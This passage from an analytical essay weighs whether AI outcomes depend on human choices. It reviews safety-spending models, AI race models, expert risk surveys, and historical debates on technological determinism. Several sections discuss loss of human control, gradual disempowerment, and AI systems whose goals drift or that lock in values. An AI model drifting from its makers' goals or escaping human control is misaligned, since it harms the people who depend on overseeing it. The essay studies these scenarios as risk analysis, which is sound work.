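Jones begins with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, as people cut back on economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If AI poses a risk at least that large, similar spending might make sense. Jones admits the analogy is limited because the pandemic was fairly short and nobody had shown that 4% was the right amount.

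The value of life gives a second route to a large number. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Whether to spend the money then depends on how much safety it buys. Jones's formula for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests a cautious figure of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP on safety could be worthwhile even if it is not very effective.

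In the central case of Jones's full model, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Spending this much is worthwhile because the lives at stake are so valuable.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. For example, the risk without any safety spending ranged from 0% to 2%. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These runs gave weight only to people alive today. When Jones also gave some weight to future generations, the share of runs in which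 the best level was at least 1% rose to 84%.

The percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that the world should spend this much. They show that spending is justified even at fairly low estimates of the risk, provided it reduces that risk. How much it would do so is the least certain input. Jones also says that the AI companies' actions have "huge externalities", meaning that much of the harm would fall on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. The model has a single decision-maker who already takes that harm into account.

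### Whether faster growth adds to the danger

Jones's first paper treats growth as something people gain by accepting risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that this trade-off is often an illusion, because faster technological progress can lower total risk.

They start with what they call state risk, which comes from living at a certain level of technology. Let A be that level, let δ(A) be the yearly danger there, and let s(A) be the speed of progress through it. Adding up the danger over all levels gives

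total accumulated danger = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA.

The probability of surviving is e raised to minus this total. Speed is in the denominator, so moving faster reduces the time spent at each dangerous level. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage that carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If the stage lasts 30 years, the total risk is 26%. Moving twice as fast shortens it to 15 years and lowers the risk to 14%. Stopping in the middle would be the worst option, since any fixed yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

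This argument works only if the danger eventually falls towards zero, because otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect a fall. In their model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. A poor society's planner accepts dangerous technologies because extra goods matter a lot. As the society grows richer, extra goods matter less and the future is worth more, so the planner spends heavily on safety. The yearly danger therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after similar curves for pollution. The danger falls fast enough to allow long-term survival only if γ is above 1, the same threshold above which Jones's planner becomes cautious.

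In the model's worked example, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The probability of long-term survival is roughly 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that probability by only about 0.7 percentage points. So the model supports the claim that faster progress can improve the odds of survival, but in this example only slightly.

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from creating a new technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. Jones's models involve this kind of risk. If each advance carries a fixed risk however quickly it comes, speed doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping would reduce it. If making several advances at once is more dangerous than making them one at a time, rushing adds to the risk unless it also prompts enough extra safety effort. AI plausibly involves both state and transition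 risk, since a company can lose control of a system already in use or of a stronger one it has just trained.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the planner's safety policy responds well to the danger. In their example where safety measures improve independently of the technology, speeding up the technology lowers the chance of long-term survival from above zero to zero. They add that their argument is not a case against regulation, because growth helps in their model largely by making regulation strict sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is usually positive and "may easily be high".

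A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), an online discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, raised a more basic objection. Countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. If so, they will keep building them however rich they become, and wealth alone won't reduce the danger.

The model also speeds up all technology at once, but people can choose among technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall pace. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, known as differential technological development, leaves more room for human choice than speeding up or slowing down all technology together.

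### What experts expect

Modellers usually turn to surveys of AI researchers to judge whether a 1% risk is too high or too low. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They describe it as the largest survey of AI researchers to date. The researchers responded in October 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

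One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which organised the survey, reports that four versions of the question produced similar answers, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. Jones's central figure of 1% is lower, but it covers only ten years, while the version quoted above set no deadline.

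Another question covered good outcomes as well as bad ones. Researchers had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. These ranged from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction. The question's wording appears on the prediction-market site Manifold, in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*.

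Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many researchers therefore think either extreme is plausible.

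There are good reasons not to rely heavily on the exact numbers. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in which year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they named years and asked for probabilities instead, the answers typically implied 34 years. Researchers also expected machines to master all tasks by 2047 but all occupations only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that attention to speculative scenarios draws effort away from addressing present harms such as discrimination and threats to privacy.

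Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, though the people listed don't all mean the same thing by "doom". Estimates also depend on who is asked. The audience at the Harvard event, who had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, gave an average of about 50% before it began.

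Forecasting panels also have problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its AI panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 and 28% to a slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later pick each scenario. The institute then corrected its report. Even with better wording, these forecasts would cover AI capability and give little information about whether people were better or worse off.

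### Forecasts that depend on policy

Most of these surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is without saying what governments and companies will do about it, so they are poor evidence for or against the dependence claim. Suppose one researcher thinks the risk is 2% if people act carefully and 30% if they don't, and considers the two equally likely. Another thinks it is 16% whatever anyone does. Both would answer 16%, although they disagree about whether choices matter. Respondents who give weight to both very good and very bad outcomes don't necessarily think choices matter either, since people can also be unsure about an outcome that nobody controls.

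Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't claim the figure is precise and argues for a pause in AI development. We can't tell from the 50% figure alone how much Irving expects a pause to help.

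A useful forecast would give a probability for each policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does this with a model of a leading AI company. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the probability of an irreversible loss of human control is 75%.

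Under the alternative policy, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original development path, at most a year behind schedule. Gan assumes that the company's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's wait it needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep up the original pace. It can use much of the rest to improve safety. The probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have got from the company's services over five years.

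The company reaches the same level of capability under both policies, so the difference between 75% and 8% is the sort of gap we would expect if outcomes depend on human choices. The comparison also shows why slowing down isn't enough by itself. A slower company spends more months running dangerous systems, and the delay reduces the total risk only if somebody uses it to make later systems safer.

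However, the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and the 8% depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. In Gan's model, halving the danger takes about three months of research with all the company's computing power, and the final system needs nearly six halvings to meet the safety limit. If research were less than 57% as productive as in Gan's main estimate, no policy could meet the limit with only a year's delay.

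The year represents a lead over a competitor, whose behaviour Gan does not model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when companies compete and there is no planner, the risk also depends on how they respond to one another.

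## Models of competition, in which nobody is free to choose

Companies and states that race one another have no single planner who can stop using a dangerous technology when the risk outweighs the gain, so each may have to match its rivals' pace or lose. This is the most serious objection to the steering claim, because every company and government might find that it would lose by being careful alone, even if careful choices would lead to a much better outcome than careless ones.

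### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. The team picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

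A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. When μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

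In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI. Suppose every team has safety level s, and one team lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is ε × s × e/μ. The team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

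s = μ/(ne).

The formula holds when μ is less than ne. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and four teams choose 0.25, which raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. Safety falls because a team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. With four teams it wins half as often as with two, but reducing safety still gains it just as much speed. Safety halves only if μ is no more than 2e. If μ is 3 and e is 1, two teams choose complete safety and four choose 0.75.

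One careful team can't solve the problem, because it would give up a lot and make the world only slightly safer. With two teams, and μ and e still at 1, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, it would be 0.5. If only one does, that team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5% and its expected payoff halves to 0.125, while the risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

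An agreement would help both teams, but each would be tempted to break it. If one team keeps to full safety, the other does best by secretly lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. The first team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the two keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. Because cheating gains so little at the start, a small penalty would hold the agreement together if somebody could detect cheating and punish it. The model includes no such enforcer, so it can't show whether people could create one. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest lowering the enmity between teams (e) by building trust and sharing discoveries, and lowering the number of teams (n) by merging them.

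### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. The table shows the probability of disaster in a few cases, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | μ | e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
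| 4 | 1 | 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, safety is highest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were more careful, the second team would have an incentive to cut corners and overtake it. The last two rows show that public knowledge can be more or less dangerous than private knowledge, depending on the model's parameters.

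The best score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied two states racing to build a dangerous military technology and made the result partly random. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and near certainty when m is 100.

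More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain in speed is worth more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may cut safety to win. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because luck matters more and even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors agree that states are at least as safe when they don't know even their own capability, but keeping them ignorant of it is hardly a practical policy.

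Emery-Xu and colleagues' best illustration is the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the race. They chose this case to illustrate their model, so it isn't an independent test.

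In the model, one state's choices can also limit another's. A democracy that dreads a disaster takes more precautions when competing with another democracy than with a rival that cares less about disasters. The danger grows if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own precautions.

Competition doesn't always force a state to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a technology before learning how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

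These models all depend on a trade-off between safety and speed. If customers avoid unreliable AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, some precautions could help a company win. In the two race models, the teams or states choose their safety levels only once and can't make agreements. Real companies can watch one another for years and change course, and some have paused their work or dropped promises to pause.

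### Competition over centuries

The race models cover one technology at a time. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, proposed in 2015 that competition can also determine how whole societies develop. Some technologies and institutions make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that adopt them tend to grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, while those that refuse tend to shrink, lose territory or give in. People may be unable to avoid the result even if they dislike it. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism, and it explains technological determinism by competition between societies rather than by the technology alone.

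Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Someone who studies one factory or town for ten years will see people argue and choose, because a factory or town can survive for a long time with a less competitive technology. But small differences in survival add up over centuries and across continents.

Suppose one of 100 equal-sized societies adopts a practice that makes its population grow 1% a year faster than the others. After a century it has about 3% of all the people, and the other societies still seem free to refuse the practice. Its share reaches 59% after 500 years and more than 99% after 1,000. With an advantage of 10% a year, it would pass half within 50 years. So if AI gave its users a large enough advantage, competition that once took centuries could limit people's choices within a lifetime. The example assumes that the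 other 99 societies don't try to copy the practice or join together against it, and states have sometimes managed to hold a technology back.

### Does rivalry speed up the use of technology?

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested part of this idea with nearly 200 years of data on 20 important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries. Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and their governments often block it to protect existing industries. Milner and Solstad expected governments to resist these industries more when they feared other states.

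They asked why technology spreads faster in some periods than in others, rather than why some countries adopt it faster. They measured how concentrated power was among states, using their shares of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. They treated an even spread of power as a sign of more competition because wars and other military disputes were more common when power was evenly spread.

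When power was more evenly spread, countries adopted technology faster. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, which is a typical amount of variation, use per person grew 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over 40 years, that is roughly a ninefold increase instead of a fivefold one. The link became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which do little to help a country resist a threat.

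They also describe how Sweden got its railways. For more than 25 years its parliament debated and rejected state funding, and attempts to build railways with private money failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament approved large public investments, which supporters compared to fortifications. By the early 1870s, Sweden was spending almost 15% of government revenue on building railways.

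Sweden refused for decades while it felt safe and changed its mind when it no longer did, which suggests that competition makes refusal harder but not impossible. The statistics also fit this, since adoption was faster in competitive periods but continued in calmer ones.

Cause and effect are hard to establish here because the world has had only one international system and power shifts slowly, so two centuries contain only a few separate periods to compare. New technology can also change which states are powerful. Milner and Solstad found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, and not the reverse, but they accept that separating the two "will always be fraught with difficulty". They studied the spread of existing technologies and found no link between concentration and how quickly people invented the 20 technologies in their study. Their results therefore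 provide little evidence about whether rivalry makes companies or states take more risks when they develop something new.

### A future nobody would have chosen

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, extends the argument much further into the future. An "evolutionary future" is one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. It needn't be bad or involve extinction.

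Assadi's main historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming. Yet early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than hunter-gatherers. Assadi thinks most people would have rejected the change if they could have decided together, though we can't know that.

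AI could produce something similar. If digital minds did most of the world's work and could copy and modify themselves, those that worked hardest might spread fastest. Their goals could gradually change until they no longer matched anything their makers wanted. In an extreme case that Bostrom has suggested, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

Assadi acknowledges evidence on the other side from modern life. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and they could compete better with cheap energy. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. But Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. Technology now changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out unsuitable practices before conditions change again. If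 progress slowed or stopped, competition could have enough time to eliminate them.

Assadi describes three ways to avoid an evolutionary future. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that people don't want even if they give an advantage. Countries might form this government voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest, perhaps after AI made its economy grow much faster than theirs.

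The second is strong coordination without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder because they hide their strengths and can't easily commit to keeping promises. AI might help by checking compliance without revealing secrets, or rivals might build machines together to enforce a treaty. But a 2015 programming contest showed how a party could cheat. The winner wrote nuclear inspection code that looked harmless but secretly accepted fake weapons, as the contest required.

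The third is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a society ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

If all three are absent, Assadi finds it hard to see how people could choose their future. The probability of an evolutionary future would then be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

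where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier solutions have failed. Someone who puts each of the three at 50% should give an evolutionary future at least a 12.5% chance. To get below 1%, they would need to put each at about 20%. The figures also assume that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first.

Assadi doesn't endorse any particular numbers. The argument's weak point is its assumption that competition would prevail whenever all three solutions are absent. This assumption is more plausible over a million years than over the next 50, and nuclear power shows that disadvantageous policies can survive for decades. A solution can also be worse than the problem, since a world government strong enough to stop competition could be a tyranny.

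In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask what it would take for deliberate choice to guide the world's long-run direction. They note that people can plan a building or a vaccination campaign, but markets, arms races and the spread of ideas still shape much of that direction without anyone choosing it. After a choice transition, some person or group could foresee new forces like these and decide which to allow. This would require enough power, foresight, concern for the long term and ability to coordinate. They think the world falls far short on the last three.

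They expect that such a transition will very probably happen at some point, and that AI could bring it closer. AI systems could help people understand the effects of their actions. They could also negotiate many more agreements than people have time for, and do so without leaking secrets. AI could instead make competition harsher. Today a company can act on its owners' or employees' values partly because its competitors also employ people with consciences and can't easily expand to replace it. Competitors run by AI might have no people with consciences and might be able to expand easily.

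*The Choice Transition* leaves open who would do the choosing. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictator or an AI system, so the steering claim could be true even if almost everybody lost their say. One reader commented that deliberate choice would have to control all competition forever, including competition among the decision-makers. That is probably too strict, because the essay requires control only over which major forces emerge, but it shows how hard a permanent transition would be.

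### Losing influence without a takeover

People might also gradually lose the ability to choose. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and criticises their paper. In their scenario, as AI becomes better than human experts at more tasks, companies replace workers and then managers. AI-made material comes to dominate culture and may exploit human weaknesses. Governments rely on AI to run the state and have less need for public participation. Eventually these institutions no longer serve human interests, and people can't reverse the change.

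A point from Cotton-Barratt and Douglas about why rulers share power strengthens the argument. Elites have some reason to keep democracy because they need workers' cooperation to create wealth. If machines did the work, a strike would no longer threaten anybody. Nobody would have to intend the final result, since each step could look reasonable to a company that would lose business if it kept its human managers and a competitor didn't.

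Jedlička objects that society in this story seems to slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that would slow it down. People who lose their jobs or see others lose theirs may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the systems. They may act well before the technology is ready, because they respond to what they expect it to do. Jedlička therefore thinks major social conflict could come first, and that the future could take many paths other than a steady decline. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people still have to decide to walk through.

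He is right that a forecast that ignores resistance is incomplete, but resistance can fail. Strikes and votes work best while companies still need workers and governments still need the public, so his objection is most convincing for the early stages. Even if resistance succeeds, a country that restricts AI could lose ground to one that doesn't.

*The Choice Transition* suggests another reason for hope. Even very competitive AI systems would probably work for some people, who could use the systems' better understanding to reach agreements that end the harmful competition. This depends on the owners keeping control of their systems, and the agreements would mainly help those owners.

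### Could early choices become permanent?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that if people do gain control over the future, their first decisions might last. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets. The main worry is AI that can do almost all human work, because whoever controlled it might be able to fix their own values indefinitely. People would have to make good choices before that happens, and they could have little time to do so.

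Values have changed in the past partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems don't age, and people can copy them. Assadi explains that AI systems could store detailed values without errors and protect the computers that hold them. If a system's goals drifted, somebody could reset it to an earlier version. If medicine stopped ageing, human leaders could also stay in power indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas add that AI could speed up research so much that the world might go very quickly from nobody having this kind of control to somebody having it.

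Nothing in history comes close to this sort of permanence, though AI might make it possible. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before Earth stops supporting life. A regime with a 1% chance each year of collapsing or changing its values has an even chance of surviving 69 years. To have an even chance of surviving 10,000 years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.007%.

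A group can preserve its values only if rivals can't defeat or outgrow it, so early choices are unlikely to become permanent unless world government, coordination or defence has already brought competition under control. If competition continues, it may gradually undo those choices, and an early mistake would matter less in the long run. The technology might also fail to work as hoped. Assadi notes that future AI systems may be little better at understanding and modifying their own workings than people are at modifying their brains, which would make it harder to check that their goals had stayed the same.

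A group with lasting control could also choose to keep its options open. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would settle its most important moral questions before committing itself. This would give people much more time to choose, but only if the group in control agreed to wait.

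## History: simultaneous inventions and technologies held back

Determinists appeal to history as well as to models of competition. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), for example, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job in the economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. They have a commercial reason to want engineers to believe that refusing to help would change nothing. That is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.

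### The case for a fixed path

Every invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the tech tree and say that people discover it rather than design it.

Their main evidence is that separate inventors often reach the same result at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

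Whole societies have also converged. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They then argue that bans fail when a technology has no good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas can also generate electricity. But in the early nineteenth century Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. Many states built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them, because no conventional weapon is a close substitute.

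The last step of the argument is to apply this to AI. Someone has to be there to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no human workers. If the same is true of nearly every job, companies that replace workers will outcompete those that only assist them, and countries that hold back will fall behind. This mechanism is similar to Dafoe's, in which competition between societies selects their technologies.

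In its strongest form, the argument is only that somebody will build any technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. Other technologies need not be inevitable. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay such an advantageous technology or regulate its use, but they deny that people can avoid it permanently.

### What simultaneous discovery can show

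The essay quotes the American sociologist Robert Merton, who did the best-known work on "multiples", his term for discoveries that several scientists make independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that the history of science contains thousands of them. He thought a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

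Discoveries depend on what researchers pay attention to, which leaves room for choice because governments, companies and the public all influence what researchers work on. Merton said that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians seldom know how many people tried and failed to make a particular discovery. He warned that if funders supported fewer people working on a problem, its solution might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

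Lists of famous coincidences also don't show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, gathered studies that estimate this. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists implies that a given project had about a 2.5% chance of being beaten to publication. Among structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, more than one team was independently working on the same thing in 2.9% of cases between 1999 and 2017. For American patent applications, the figure was about 0.02%.

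Suppose a researcher drops a project, and each year somebody else has a 2.5% chance of completing it. The chance that nobody does within 20 years is 0.975²⁰, or 60%. But researchers crowd into problems that look important. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the yearly chance for an important idea is 10%, the chance that it goes undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that individual researchers' choices have fairly little effect on the main body of human knowledge but do shape its more specialized parts.

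Periods of isolation also suggest that the details of research can differ. During the First World War, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics diverged. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, then learned as the Cold War ended that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems.

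Many well-funded teams are looking for the same improvements in AI, so if one company abandons a promising method, another will probably find it. But progress could slow much more if they all held back. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of finding a method. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given year is 65%. If one company gives up, the chance falls only to 61%. If all ten cut back until each has a 1% chance, it falls to just under 10%. Evidence from simultaneous inventions therefore supports the view that one company can't steer AI alone, but not the view that a group of companies or states couldn't.

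Simultaneous discovery doesn't show how people will use an invention. Hall and Héroult's simultaneous discovery made cheap aluminium likely, but it didn't determine who would benefit. Simultaneous discovery also doesn't determine the order of inventions that don't depend on each other. A tool for defending computers against an attack might come before or after the tool for carrying it out, and that order could matter a great deal.

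### Replies to the essay

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* gives the longest reply. The title refers to the Protestant reformer John Calvin's teaching that God decides before people are born whether to save them. Drago has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to serve individual users rather than replace them.

Drago argues that societies have often missed or ignored useful technologies. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians say this was because they lacked suitable animals, but people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves. The Incas had llamas, but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using carts. Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases are good evidence against a fixed order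 of invention, but weaker evidence against the claim that competition eventually spreads whatever works, since wheeled transport later became common in Mexico.

Drago also thinks people who believed automation was inevitable wouldn't need to recruit anyone to achieve it. This is less convincing, because someone can be sure automation will come and still want it sooner. Barnett and colleagues take this position when they call hastening the revolution or leaving it to others the "only real choice". But if one company can bring full automation forward, it can also shorten the time everyone else has to prepare.

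The essay neglects the route to the outcome, which is its most important gap for the claim that AI outcomes depend on human choices. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by keller, shows this gap best. keller is a self-described technodeterminist who believes that the way a society produces things largely predicts how its rulers treat people. On that view, full automation is worrying because a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. *Water Above the Ocean* points out that lakes and glaciers can hold water far above the sea for a very long time.

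The reply's comparison with the end of the British Empire makes the same point. keller thinks the colonies' independence was inevitable because Britain was too small to rule such distant places forever. But Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if every plausible future includes full automation, those futures could differ just as widely.

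Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, objects that the argument assumes humanity's present inability to coordinate is permanent. A civilisation that coordinated better could choose which technologies to develop, and AI might help to build that coordination. This possibility isn't evidence that it will happen, but anyone forecasting the whole future has to rule it out.

Belief that a technology is inevitable may help make it so. Fisher and Severini (2025) make this argument in *Making AI Inevitable* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. They say that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to get it first. They don't measure this effect, but the American missile build-up after false reports of a Soviet lead shows that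 it can happen.

Fisher and Severini also give examples of how badly long-range extrapolation can fail. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that by 2025 the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". In 2005 Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a curve that levels off to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72%. American use has since passed 90%. Both men assumed that the curve they chose would continue to hold, and a confident claim about the whole future of technology has the same weakness.

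### Could any evidence refute the thesis?

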